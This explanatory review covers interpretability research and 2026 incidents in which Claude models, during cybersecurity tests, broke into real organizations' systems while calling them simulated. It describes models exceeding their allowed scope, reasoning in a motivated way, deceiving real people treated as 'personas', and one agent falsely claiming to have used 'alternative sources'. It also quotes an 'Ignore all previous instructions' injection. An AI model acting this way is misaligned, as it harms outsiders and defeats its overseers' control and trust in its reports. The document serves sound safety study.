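| Instructions and the customer's question | −9 | |
| The same, plus the memory of well-rated refunds | −3 | 6 |
| The same, plus the shipping record | −2.5 | 0.5 |

A gain of 6 means that the memory made the refund about 400 times as likely. The method then scores each sentence $s$ in the memory by adding two quantities. One is how far the log-probability falls when the sentence is deleted. The other is the log-probability given that sentence alone, minus the log-probability given the full history $C$ up to that point. The full-history terms cancel, leaving

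$$\text{score}(s)=\log p(a\mid s)-\log p(a\mid C\setminus s)$$

The score is the log-probability given only the sentence, minus the log-probability given the rest of the history. Suppose the log-probability of the refund is −5 given only "The refund received a top rating", and −8 given the history without that sentence. The sentence then scores 3. For "The customer had ordered a lamp", the two values might be −12 and −3.1, for a score of −8.9, so the method would pick out the sentence about the rating.

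Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight other runs by an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B. In one, an email contained planted instructions to send private data to a stranger, and the method identified the sentence that began "Ignore all previous instructions". In another, the agent failed to find a report but wrote a training manual about it anyway, claiming to have used "alternative sources". The method traced the manual to details in the user's request, which helped show that the claim was false.

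Five people marked the sentences in each run that they thought were most likely to have contributed to the action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. The method's top-ranked sentence was one of these 94% of the time, compared with 81% for a simpler method that only deletes sentences. With eight runs, this difference could come from two or three passages. The comparison also measures agreement with people's expectations, which may differ from what influenced the model.

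The order of events also affects the gains. If the agent reads the memory and then writes "I should offer a refund", that sentence may receive a large gain even though the memory prompted it. In a similar case, an agent recommended gentle exercise to a user with an injured knee, and the highest gain went to the agent's own earlier reply about the injury rather than to the user's report of it.

The method requires the whole history and the model's output probabilities, but it doesn't identify an internal mechanism, so it can't show whether the memory acted through retrieval heads or through a direction like the one Minder and colleagues found. A company that wants to prevent more unrequested refunds may not need to know the mechanism, since it could delete the memory and rerun the agent to see what it does.

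### Relying on a document and reading it correctly

An interpreter can often tell that a model is relying on a document without seeing the document. The retrieval-head probe does this well when the document conflicts with memory, but it doesn't show whether the model read the document correctly. Suppose a shop's records show that order 4471 has shipped and order 4417 has not. A customer asks about 4417, and the assistant copies "shipped" from the row for 4471. The probe would correctly identify the document as the source of the answer, even though the answer is wrong.

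RAGLens might catch some mistakes of this kind, because it can detect a mismatch without being given the document. But it relies on the model's own comparison of the answer with the record, and a model that confused the two rows while writing may confuse them again. Someone with the record, or with a copy reconstructed from the activations, could check the answer against it directly.

To test this division, researchers could write many pairs of records, swapping the values in two rows so that the same answer is right for one record and wrong for the other. They would collect the model's natural answers, then edit one row at a time to find out which row each answer came from, or whether it came from memory. For some questions, the answer the model remembers should match the record. The researchers would train one activation probe to identify the source and another to detect misreadings, then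 test both on kinds of document not used in training. They would compare the probes with a strong model that read only the record and the answer.

If the division is right, the source probe should still work on the new documents, but the misreading probe should do much worse than the strong model on answers copied from the wrong row. If the misreading probe did as well as the strong model, an interpreter could check whether the assistant had read the record correctly without access to it.

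## Whether the world outside the text matters: Claude models that took the internet for a simulation

Someone with the shop's order record can use it to check whether the assistant read it correctly, but not whether the shop exists. In 2026 the same gap between the text and the world had serious consequences in tests of Claude models' hacking skills. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did. In several runs they broke into the systems of real organizations while describing their targets as part of the exercise. Anthropic first concluded that the models believed this description. Six weeks later, after rereading the transcripts, editing the evidence shown to the models and examining their activations, it withdrew that claim as too strong.

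### The incidents and the first explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three cases from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a secret piece of data from a machine in an invented company's network. An outside firm built the exercises, and a misunderstanding between the firm and Anthropic had left the internet connection open. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits.

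| Model | What it did | How it described its target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful package in PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and accessed a security company's database | A simulated internet |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its assigned target shut down | A replica of the internet, until it recognized a real company and stopped |
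| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took and altered user data from a company whose name nearly matched the fictional one | A real company that was part of the exercise |

Anthropic wrote in July that Mythos 5 had believed the repository was simulated. The company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's disposition to act as its developers intend). It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

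By August 31, Anthropic suspected motivated reasoning and recklessness but had not yet determined whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their targets were real (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It published its full analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), on September 9, and said there that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It also disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that never called its environment simulated broke its own target, tried eight times to abandon the task, and then attacked outside systems.

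### The same evidence with and without its history

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognize the real internet at all, the researchers showed separate copies of it each tool output from the run, without the preceding text. They asked whether the output was evidence of a real system or a simulated one. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as probably real. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated an output as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or 1%. It had treated 72% as belonging to the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%. (Three cases are 1% of about 270 actions, and the run had nearly 1,900, so these percentages must leave out most of the run.)

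Anthropic concludes that the context biased how the model read its evidence. Context clearly mattered, but some of its influence could have been reasonable. The copies had not read that there was no internet access, and they had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the network is real, given tool outputs $e_1,\dots,e_n$, are

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\text{sim}\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{sim})}\cdot\frac{P(e_1,\dots,e_n\mid \text{real})}{P(e_1,\dots,e_n\mid \text{sim})}$$

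Suppose the prompt puts the initial odds of a real network at 1 to 1,000, and each output is twice as likely to come from a real network as from a simulated one. One output raises the odds only to 1 to 500, but ten independent outputs multiply the initial odds by 1,024 and make them about even. A model that dismissed each output separately because of the prompt would fail to account for their combined weight.

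This evidence can't weaken the hypothesis that the model is using a perfect replica of the internet, because a replica would produce the same outputs as the real one and the last fraction would stay at 1. The research model settled on nearly this hypothesis after deliberating for about 50,000 tokens. The main reason to reject it is that nobody is likely to copy the whole internet for one exercise. Separate copies of the research model classified 66% of the evidence from its deliberation as real, compared with 31% in its original reasoning. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model wrongly decided in favor of a simulation 75% of the time.

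The comparison also suggests that an interpreter needs more text than a single tool output. Anyone who tried to predict from one output how Mythos 5 had interpreted it would usually have been wrong.

### Questions in the middle of a run

The researchers next cut the transcript at many points, inserted a question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and sampled its answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, about 88% of the answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, at about action 1,400.

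It then jumped to about 40% after a compaction, in which software replaces a model's long history with a summary. The compaction changed the text in the context window but not the network, which was real throughout. Anthropic does not explain why the summary had this effect.

The model's answers also depended on how the question was worded. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that its operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It then withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

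Anthropic points out that the answers contradict each other, so they can't all be honest reports of what the model believed. That assumes the model held one belief throughout. It may instead have formed a new estimate each time it was asked, in response to the question as well as the earlier evidence. If so, the answers would be poor evidence of what it represented while it was acting, even if they were all sincere.

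### Changing the evidence

Resampling does not rely on the model's answers about itself. The researchers reran Mythos 5 for five turns from two points: action 58, when it was still exploring, and action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. They edited the text just before each point to suggest either a real network or a simulated one.

At action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of reruns, and signs of a real network raised this to 88%. But it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns with or without those signs. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of reruns, and neither real-looking nor fake-looking evidence had a clear effect. When the researchers asked at the end of the reruns about effects on real people or systems, 17% of answers acknowledged such effects after real-looking evidence, 10% with no edit and 3% after fake-looking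 evidence. The 17% and 10% figures are too uncertain to tell apart.

So the model's statements about its environment depended on the evidence much more than its actions did. Someone who interpreted the model from its statements alone might have expected it to stop when it began to suspect that the target was real.

A plainer edit did change Mythos 5's behavior. The researchers added a line to the previous tool output stating that the machine was a live host on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. The line had this effect even though it was no longer true in the reruns, where another Claude model was making up the tool results and there was no real company at the other end of the connection.

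In another set of reruns, the user explicitly reminded Mythos 5 not to touch any system outside its task, but even this reminder soon stopped having an effect.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity creates a kind of momentum, which may also have biased its reading of new evidence.

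#### The other two models

Resampling weakened the encouraging conclusion about the research model. When the researchers replayed up to ten actions from the point where it had recognized a real company, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. Replacing the company's name with an invented one reduced this to 0%, and starting its reasoning with a statement that the target was real raised it to 100%. Whether the model would eventually have stopped anyway depends on how its successive decisions are related. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance, the probability of stopping within $n$ stretches would be

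$$1-(1-0.055)^n$$

which is about 43% after 100 actions and continues to rise. If the decisions were strongly correlated, most runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When asked during the attack, it said the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorization 75% of the time. Its usual explanation for the authorization was that the company had an arrangement with the organizers. Adding a record that the company had existed for years barely changed the share of reruns in which it engaged the target, from 69% to 67%. A notice forbidding access reduced the share to 23%, most of which was only reading, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero.

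For Opus 4.7, the relevant fact was an agreement between people. Neither the activations nor a complete map of the network would show whether the company had consented, so an interpreter would have to ask the company or see the contract.

### What the activation readings measured

Anthropic used two tools to examine whether Mythos 5's written statements matched its internal states. The natural language autoencoder describes activations in words. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word in a collection of text. If an activation resembles those that usually come before "perhaps", the model may be representing doubt even if it writes something else.

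The researchers used the T-lens to look for words of uncertainty in sentences that stated without hedging that the environment was simulated. Such words were elevated at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The difference is small, and a score for a single word doesn't show whether the model was uncertain about the network, whether the next command would work, or something else.

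The autoencoder's descriptions were more specific. The model had explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the descriptions indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text neither used the word "real" nor questioned the simulation. According to one description, the network was real. According to another, a real checkout page had loaded, though "real" may only mean that the page worked. Anthropic reports no comparable rate for actions in which the model did not mention a simulation, so it is hard to know how much of the 19% is background noise.

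The researchers also applied the autoencoder to answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless. Because the autoencoder's descriptions vary, they generated five for each activation and counted an answer only if at least three of the five sets described rationalization at ten or more tokens. Of 2,430 answers, 103 (4%) met this standard. Some descriptions described the model as building a justification for continuing. But Anthropic acknowledges that such a description may just summarize the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated and would probably have gone on with the task afterward.

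The research model provided a better comparison. When asked whether it would continue if it knew that the target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225, it continued with its task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. The autoencoder detected signs of rationalization in 10 of the 210, and no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This difference suggests that the signal is more than noise, but it rests on only ten answers.

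Anthropic calls the results for Mythos 5 weakly suggestive and inconclusive on their own. The autoencoder can produce unfounded output, and both tools are sensitive to details of their design and give results that are open to interpretation. The company puts more trust in the written reasoning and the answers to questions, mainly because researchers have more experience with them. That preference is surprising here, because written statements had led the company to the wrong conclusion. The strongest evidence against taking those statements at face value came from the isolated tool outputs and the edited transcripts, neither of which required access to activations.

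### A second incident, with the internet deliberately connected

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, had a similar incident in July with Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a stranger's software project, while referring to the people it was deceiving as "personas".

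AISI was more cautious about the model's beliefs than Anthropic had been a few days earlier. Axios reported in August 2026, in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, that AISI was not yet sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then tested this by editing the model's memory. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the compaction summary from just before the model submitted the code, indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the tool results, or asked it about the maintainer.

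With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The same mismatch between answers and actions appeared in most of the other models tested, including two from OpenAI.

They also listed 15 kinds of argument that the maintainer was simulated, all of which they judged clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 saw a file meant for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers use, and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model in the comparison. The researchers call its reasoning motivated mainly because all of those arguments supported the conclusion that let it continue.

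These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line was enough. The position of the text may explain part of the difference. Anthropic placed its line in the latest tool output, while Järviniemi and colleagues placed theirs in a summary and let the model run for up to 50 turns. Anthropic's reminders lost more than half their effect within three turns. The tasks and the measures of an attack also differed.

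METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, agreed in September to investigate the Claude incidents, and AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR's separate October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), draws only on Anthropic's August risk report.

### Whether the environment determines what a model believes

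In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers should try to interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes toward propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside. One goal, which he calls thought logging, is to record all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. A log for Mythos 5 would have to record whether the model believed that the package repository was simulated. This raises the older question of whether what a state represents depends only on what is inside the thinker or also on what the thinker is connected to.

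Hilary Putnam argued for the second answer in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and a duplicate on Twin Earth could have been alike in every internal respect that matters. Yet the person on Earth would have used the word "water" to refer to H₂O, and the duplicate would have used it to refer to the other liquid.

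In "Individualism and the Mental" (1979), Tyler Burge extended the argument from the meanings of words to the contents of beliefs, and from differences in chemistry to differences in social convention. In his example, a patient thinks that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The belief is false, because arthritis affects only joints. If he had grown up with the same internal history in a community that used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, he would have had a different belief, one that was not about arthritis and could have been true.

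This position is called *content externalism*. Internalists reply that the duplicates share at least some kind of content, often called narrow content, which explains why they reason and act alike.

Suppose that Mythos 5 processes the same tokens in two runs, one connected to the real internet and the other to a perfect replica. Its activations are identical in both runs, but if it concludes that a repository is simulated, it is wrong in the first run and right in the second.

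Whether the environment also determines *what* the model believes depends on the theory of content. For an internalist, the model has the same belief in both runs and is right in only one. For many externalists, the two beliefs are about different things, because "this repository" refers to a public service in one run and to a copy in the other. But the name "PyPI" plausibly refers to the real repository in both runs, because the model learned it in training from text about that repository. Similarly, a traveler who had just landed on Twin Earth would still mean H₂O by "water". An externalist interpreter would therefore want to know about the model's training as well as what it is currently connected to.

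Training could also make it unclear what a model's "simulated" state represents. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, and suspects that this inclines its models to conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure. If a state represents whatever reliably accompanied it in training, this one could represent either "this is a simulation" or "a risky action will harm nobody here", because the two were usually true together in those environments. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by comparing activations in a simulation where an action would destroy a user's only copy of some work with activations on a real server set up for harmless experiments.

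The dispute between internalists and externalists does not settle whether Mythos 5 was sincere, because either side can accept or deny that it believed it was in a simulation. The harder problem is that its answers suggested one belief and its actions another. Someone who identifies beliefs by what a system will say may conclude that, after the edits to its summary, Mythos 5 believed the maintainer was real. Someone who identifies beliefs by what guides action may conclude that it did not believe this, or that it did and attacked anyway.

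Whether the model's reasoning was biased also doesn't depend on whether the network was real, because biased reasoning can reach a true conclusion. If the incident had taken place in a perfect replica of the internet, the model would have been right that it was in a simulation, but its reasoning would have been just as biased.

### What tests in simulations can show

After the incidents, AISI restricted internet access and began monitoring its evaluations as they run, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Testing agents in simulated networks is safer, but a model tested this way is right if it says it is in a simulation. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Claude Opus 5 in 31%. Every harmful run included signs that the model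 regarded at least part of the situation as fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors.

These rates are hard to apply to real networks. The test would overstate the risk if a model attacked because it had correctly recognized a simulation, and understate it if the model held back because it suspected an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of both in 100 simulated scenarios. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs, but in 89% it wrote that its tool results were fabricated. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver such code in 0.3% of runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. But the newer Claude models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in 2% of runs.

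The difficulty comes from differences between simulated and real text. If a simulation produced the same tokens as a real network, the model would choose its actions with the same probabilities, so the test would show exactly how it would behave on the real network. Simulators rarely match real text this closely, since a language model that invents web pages and messages leaves traces of its style. Evaluators could measure the gap with Anthropic's method, by giving copies of the model single tool outputs from real and simulated runs and asking which are real. If the copies could not tell them apart, the simulation would be a fairly good substitute at the level of single outputs. Catching contradictions between outputs would require longer excerpts.

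Even an imperfect simulation can provide evidence about a model's reasoning. Evaluators can check whether the model's arguments follow from what it has read, and whether it applies the same standard to signs of reality and signs of simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behavior in tests as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says its environment is simulated. The incidents support this recommendation, since Mythos 5 said that real people were simulated.

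To interpret such runs later, researchers need the model's full reasoning and the exact text in its context window at every step, including the summaries that replaced earlier history. They also need the same version of the model to recompute its activations and resample its choices. None of this would establish whether the network was real, so they also need separate records of what each address was connected to, which tool results came from a simulator, and which systems the owners had agreed to let the model attack.

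Anthropic's search shows why such records should not depend on transcripts alone. Its first review covered about 141,000 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, but missed other runs that had also been connected. It found the fourth incident only when it assembled transcripts for METR, and then searched a broader selection of about 481 million transcripts.

Anthropic now also asks its testing partners to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The claim was false in these tests and gave the models a reason to think whatever they reached was fake. An instruction applies whether or not the model thinks the network is real, so evaluators can tell from the transcript that a model has broken it without working out what the model believed.

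## Whether activations reveal anything the transcript does not

Anthropic's best evidence about Mythos 5 came from reading and editing text, while its activation readings were inconclusive. Some researchers suspect this is usual, because most of what an activation reading contains comes from the context. If a verbalizer describes an activation in the shop's assistant as "a customer asking about a parcel", it has recovered the customer's question, which anyone can read in the transcript. On this view, a tool that reads activations is worth using only if it beats the transcript-only baseline, an equally capable reader who has only the text.

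*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves a version of this claim. Let $T$ be the text up to some token, $h$ an activation at that token, and $Z$ a verbalizer's description of $h$. Let $Y$ be the truth of a claim that the text settles, such as whether the customer gave an order number. Then

$$I(Y;Z)\;\le\; I(Y;h)\;\le\; I(Y;T)$$

where $I$ measures how much each quantity reveals about $Y$. A description might still make a fact easier to find, but it can't contain more about such a claim than the text does.

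The proof doesn't cover claims that the text leaves open. Activations also depend on the model's weights, which may encode a secret or an unwanted tendency that never shows up in the transcript. Someone who has the text but not the weights can't infer these, so activations could add information. Researchers disagree about how much of it existing tools recover.

### Benchmarks that a text reader can pass

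Researchers had considered a verbalizer successful if it could answer factual questions from a model's activations. For example, the target model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer must name the country's currency. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to a model that had only the text. The table shows average accuracy on six kinds of fact, including athletes' sports and the constellations of stars.

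| What the reader received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at all tokens (LIT, a trained verbalizer) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| One activation (Patchscopes, which needs no training) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes scored lowest even though it produced one answer for each layer of the model and was marked correct on a question if any of those answers was right.

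The text-only reader was a copy of the target model, so it had learned the same facts. The tie on Llama therefore doesn't prove that LIT made no use of the target's knowledge. But this benchmark can't show whether LIT read "dollar" from the activations or recovered only the words "United States" and supplied "dollar" from its own knowledge.

To test whether that second route was possible, Li and colleagues trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct input text from activations. They then gave the reconstructed text, without any activations, to an ordinary copy of Llama. With text reconstructed from all the activations at layer 15, Llama averaged 0.64 across the six tasks, the same as with the original text. With text reconstructed from a single activation, it averaged about 0.3, while Patchscopes averaged about 0.1 when limited to layer 15 and one answer. The theorem on recovering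 prompts shows that an activation almost always identifies its prompt in principle, but in this experiment an imperfect reconstruction was enough to pass the benchmark.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a verbalizer reports the target model's knowledge or its own. They invented people, each with a home country, a favorite food and four other attributes, and trained the target, but not the verbalizer, on their biographies.

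| Attributes of the invented people | LIT's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Typical of someone with that name | 33% |
| The same attributes, shuffled among the people | 3.5% |
| Made-up countries, foods and so on | 0% |

A verbalizer can often guess a country from a name. After the shuffling, its answers matched the stereotypes for those names better than they matched what the target had learned. The zero in the last row is weaker evidence, because the verbalizer would have had to produce names it had never seen.

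In a more worrying reverse experiment, Li and colleagues taught the made-up facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. LIT still gave the taught answer 27% of the time, compared with 24% when both models had learned the facts. Some of these answers must be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But a verbalizer that reported the target's knowledge should have done much worse when the target had not learned the facts.

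### Predicting the effect of an edit

The study by Li and colleagues did not cover natural language autoencoders, and its questions had answers that a reader could supply from general knowledge. In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested newer tools on a harder question, which was why a model had behaved as it did. Their pipeline, called CHIVE, has four steps:

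1. **Sample.** The pipeline runs a target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags surprising behavior. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses it misstated the range of numbers that the function returns.
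3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses, and measures how often the behavior now occurs. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 responses.
4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and the pipeline discards weakly supported cases.

The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points (true claims) or by at most 15 (false ones). The false claims were plausible because the investigating agent had thought each of those edits worth trying.

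A predictor then received the transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that read the target's activations. They could not edit the prompt or change activations, since that would have amounted to running the experiment. The table shows the AUCs of three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
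|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and the number of tokens Opus could inspect. Opus's AUC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. They also found no improvement with a second target, Qwen3-8B, or when they removed the filters that selected the clearest claims.

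### Why the tools did not help

The predictors used what the tools gave them, and sometimes this improved their predictions. Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. One claim was that Gemma would change its answer if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions showed no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can write from models that can't. The predictor therefore lowered its probability for the claim from 0.50 to 0.25, and adding the requirement did not change Gemma's answer.

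In another case, a user asked about the goals of Twitch streamers without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool, and changing the default stopped the behavior. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had recalled a celebrity's name and wrongly lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32.

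Overall, the autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would do nothing. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that worked and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem was that the tools' outputs rarely included causes. Each claim connects a feature of the prompt to a behavior. The outputs almost always mentioned both, but both were already visible in the transcript. Among 479 edits that changed Gemma's behavior, the descriptions the predictor requested included the causal link for only three (0.6%). Describing every token in the transcript raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of the edits that changed behavior and 30% of those that didn't. Adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUC by 0.001.

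Activations may not contain the causal link between parameter names and an error. Saying that the names caused the error is a claim about what would have happened with other names, and an activation comes from a single run. Or the activations may contain the link, but interpretability tools miss it.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a learned summary of the activations at all earlier tokens. Most of their tests improved, but the verbalizer got no better at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

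### Whether a hint caused the answer

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports evidence for the alternative. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion. If a model chose the hinted option only when the hint was present, the hint had caused its answer. In a matched control, the same hint pointed to the option the model would have chosen anyway. The two transcripts look alike, so only the run without the hint shows whether the hint caused the answer.

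Several readers had to rank the true account of the cause above the false one. The paper scores each reader by

$$\text{gain}=\frac{A-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

where $A$ is the reader's AUC with the right evidence and $A_0$ its AUC with evidence from another case. If the right evidence raises the AUC from 0.5 to 0.6, the gain is 20%.

Readers who knew the correct answers could have guessed that a model choosing a wrong option had followed the hint. To prevent this, one comparison used only hints that pointed to wrong options. In that comparison, a language model reading the transcript gained 17% for Qwen and 4% for Gemma. No reader that relied on the autoencoder gained more than 8%, and none of the roughly 1,100 descriptions mentioned a hint.

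A linear probe on the same activations did find the difference. On the questions that Qwen would have got wrong even without a hint, the probe's AUC was 0.84, although with few examples the confidence interval ran from 0.67 to 0.96. So for this task the activations contained information about the cause that the verbalizer did not report.

This still doesn't show that activations reveal more than text, because the probe, unlike the transcript reader, was trained on labeled cases. A text classifier trained on the same cases might also have learned which questions lead a model to follow a hint.

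The descriptions also lost information about the text. In another experiment, readers had to pick the true account of a conversation from a list in which the others had one or two details wrong. A language model gained 99.7% from the transcript, compared with 12% from the autoencoder's descriptions for Qwen and 26% from those for Gemma.

### A library of activations and texts

In *Retrieval is Enough* (July 2026), Balasubramanian and Feizi raised a different doubt about trained tools. Sparse autoencoders and activation oracles learn from large collections of activations and the texts that produced them. Balasubramanian and Feizi suspected that such a tool is in effect a "lossy database" of these pairs, and that an agent might do as well by looking up the original pairs.

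Their system, HARP, stores 26 million activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, each with a snippet of its source text. An agent built on GPT-4o mini receives an activation $a$ to interpret, but never the text that produced it. To find the main concepts in the activation, the agent works in a loop:

1. It retrieves the stored activations most similar to $a$ and reads their snippets.
2. It proposes a theme that the snippets share, such as music, and averages the matching activations into a vector $u$ of length one.
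3. It removes the theme from the activation, leaving $a'=a-(u^\top a)\,u$.
4. It searches again with $a'$ to find the next theme.

HARP named more of the main concepts in legislative summaries and Wikipedia passages than either trained tool. Its original library contained few legal documents, which hurt its performance on the legislative summaries, but adding more solved the problem without any training. The table shows its results on other tasks.

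| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a given concept (AUC) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| The same, against closely related text (AUC) | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Identify the gender a model assumes its user has | 94% | 91% | 72% |
| Identify a model's secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |

Only some of these results test retrieval. To detect concepts and gender, the agent wrote its own contrasting sentences, ran them through the model, and built a probe from the difference. For the secret words, it used the library, and a single search recovered most of what the oracle could.

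HARP suggests that much of what trained tools offer comes from pairing activations with text. An interpreter can make sense of an unfamiliar vector by seeing which other texts produce similar ones. HARP did well without the activation's own context, which supports reading activations alone, provided the interpreter has a good reference library.

The study doesn't show that HARP would beat someone who had the input. A person could read a Wikipedia passage and list its main concepts. The models with secret words give hints in their replies, and a transcript reader could have used these to guess the word, but HARP did not receive them.

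### The replies and the evidence for them

Karvonen and colleagues note in their summary that CHIVE differs from the audits in which Anthropic uses these tools. Most of the behaviors in CHIVE were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. Auditors study more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, which a model may represent more distinctly. Karvonen and colleagues offer no evidence that models do, and they consider failure on simple, checkable cases a discouraging sign for cases that are harder to check.

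#### Unspoken states

Auditors often want to know what a model represented, for example that it was concealing something, rather than which words caused an action. Evidence that activations can reveal this comes mostly from models that researchers trained to keep secrets. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the same verbalizer to three versions of a model, each with a different secret word, as they processed identical text. The verbalizer produced a different answer for each version, so it was not just recovering the input. An autoencoder also helped Anthropic audit a model with a hidden motive.

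These may be unusually easy cases. Karvonen and colleagues note that narrow training often leaves a concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In CHIVE, by contrast, the cause was an ordinary part of the prompt. Even on specially trained models, activation tools don't always do better. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that in the AuditBench study of 56 models with hidden behaviors, tools without access to internals outperformed tools with access.

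There is less evidence for models without implanted secrets. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period and the native language of an essay's author. Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, so it had represented things that it couldn't report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, using only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either source. So whether activations reveal anything new depends partly on who reads the transcript.

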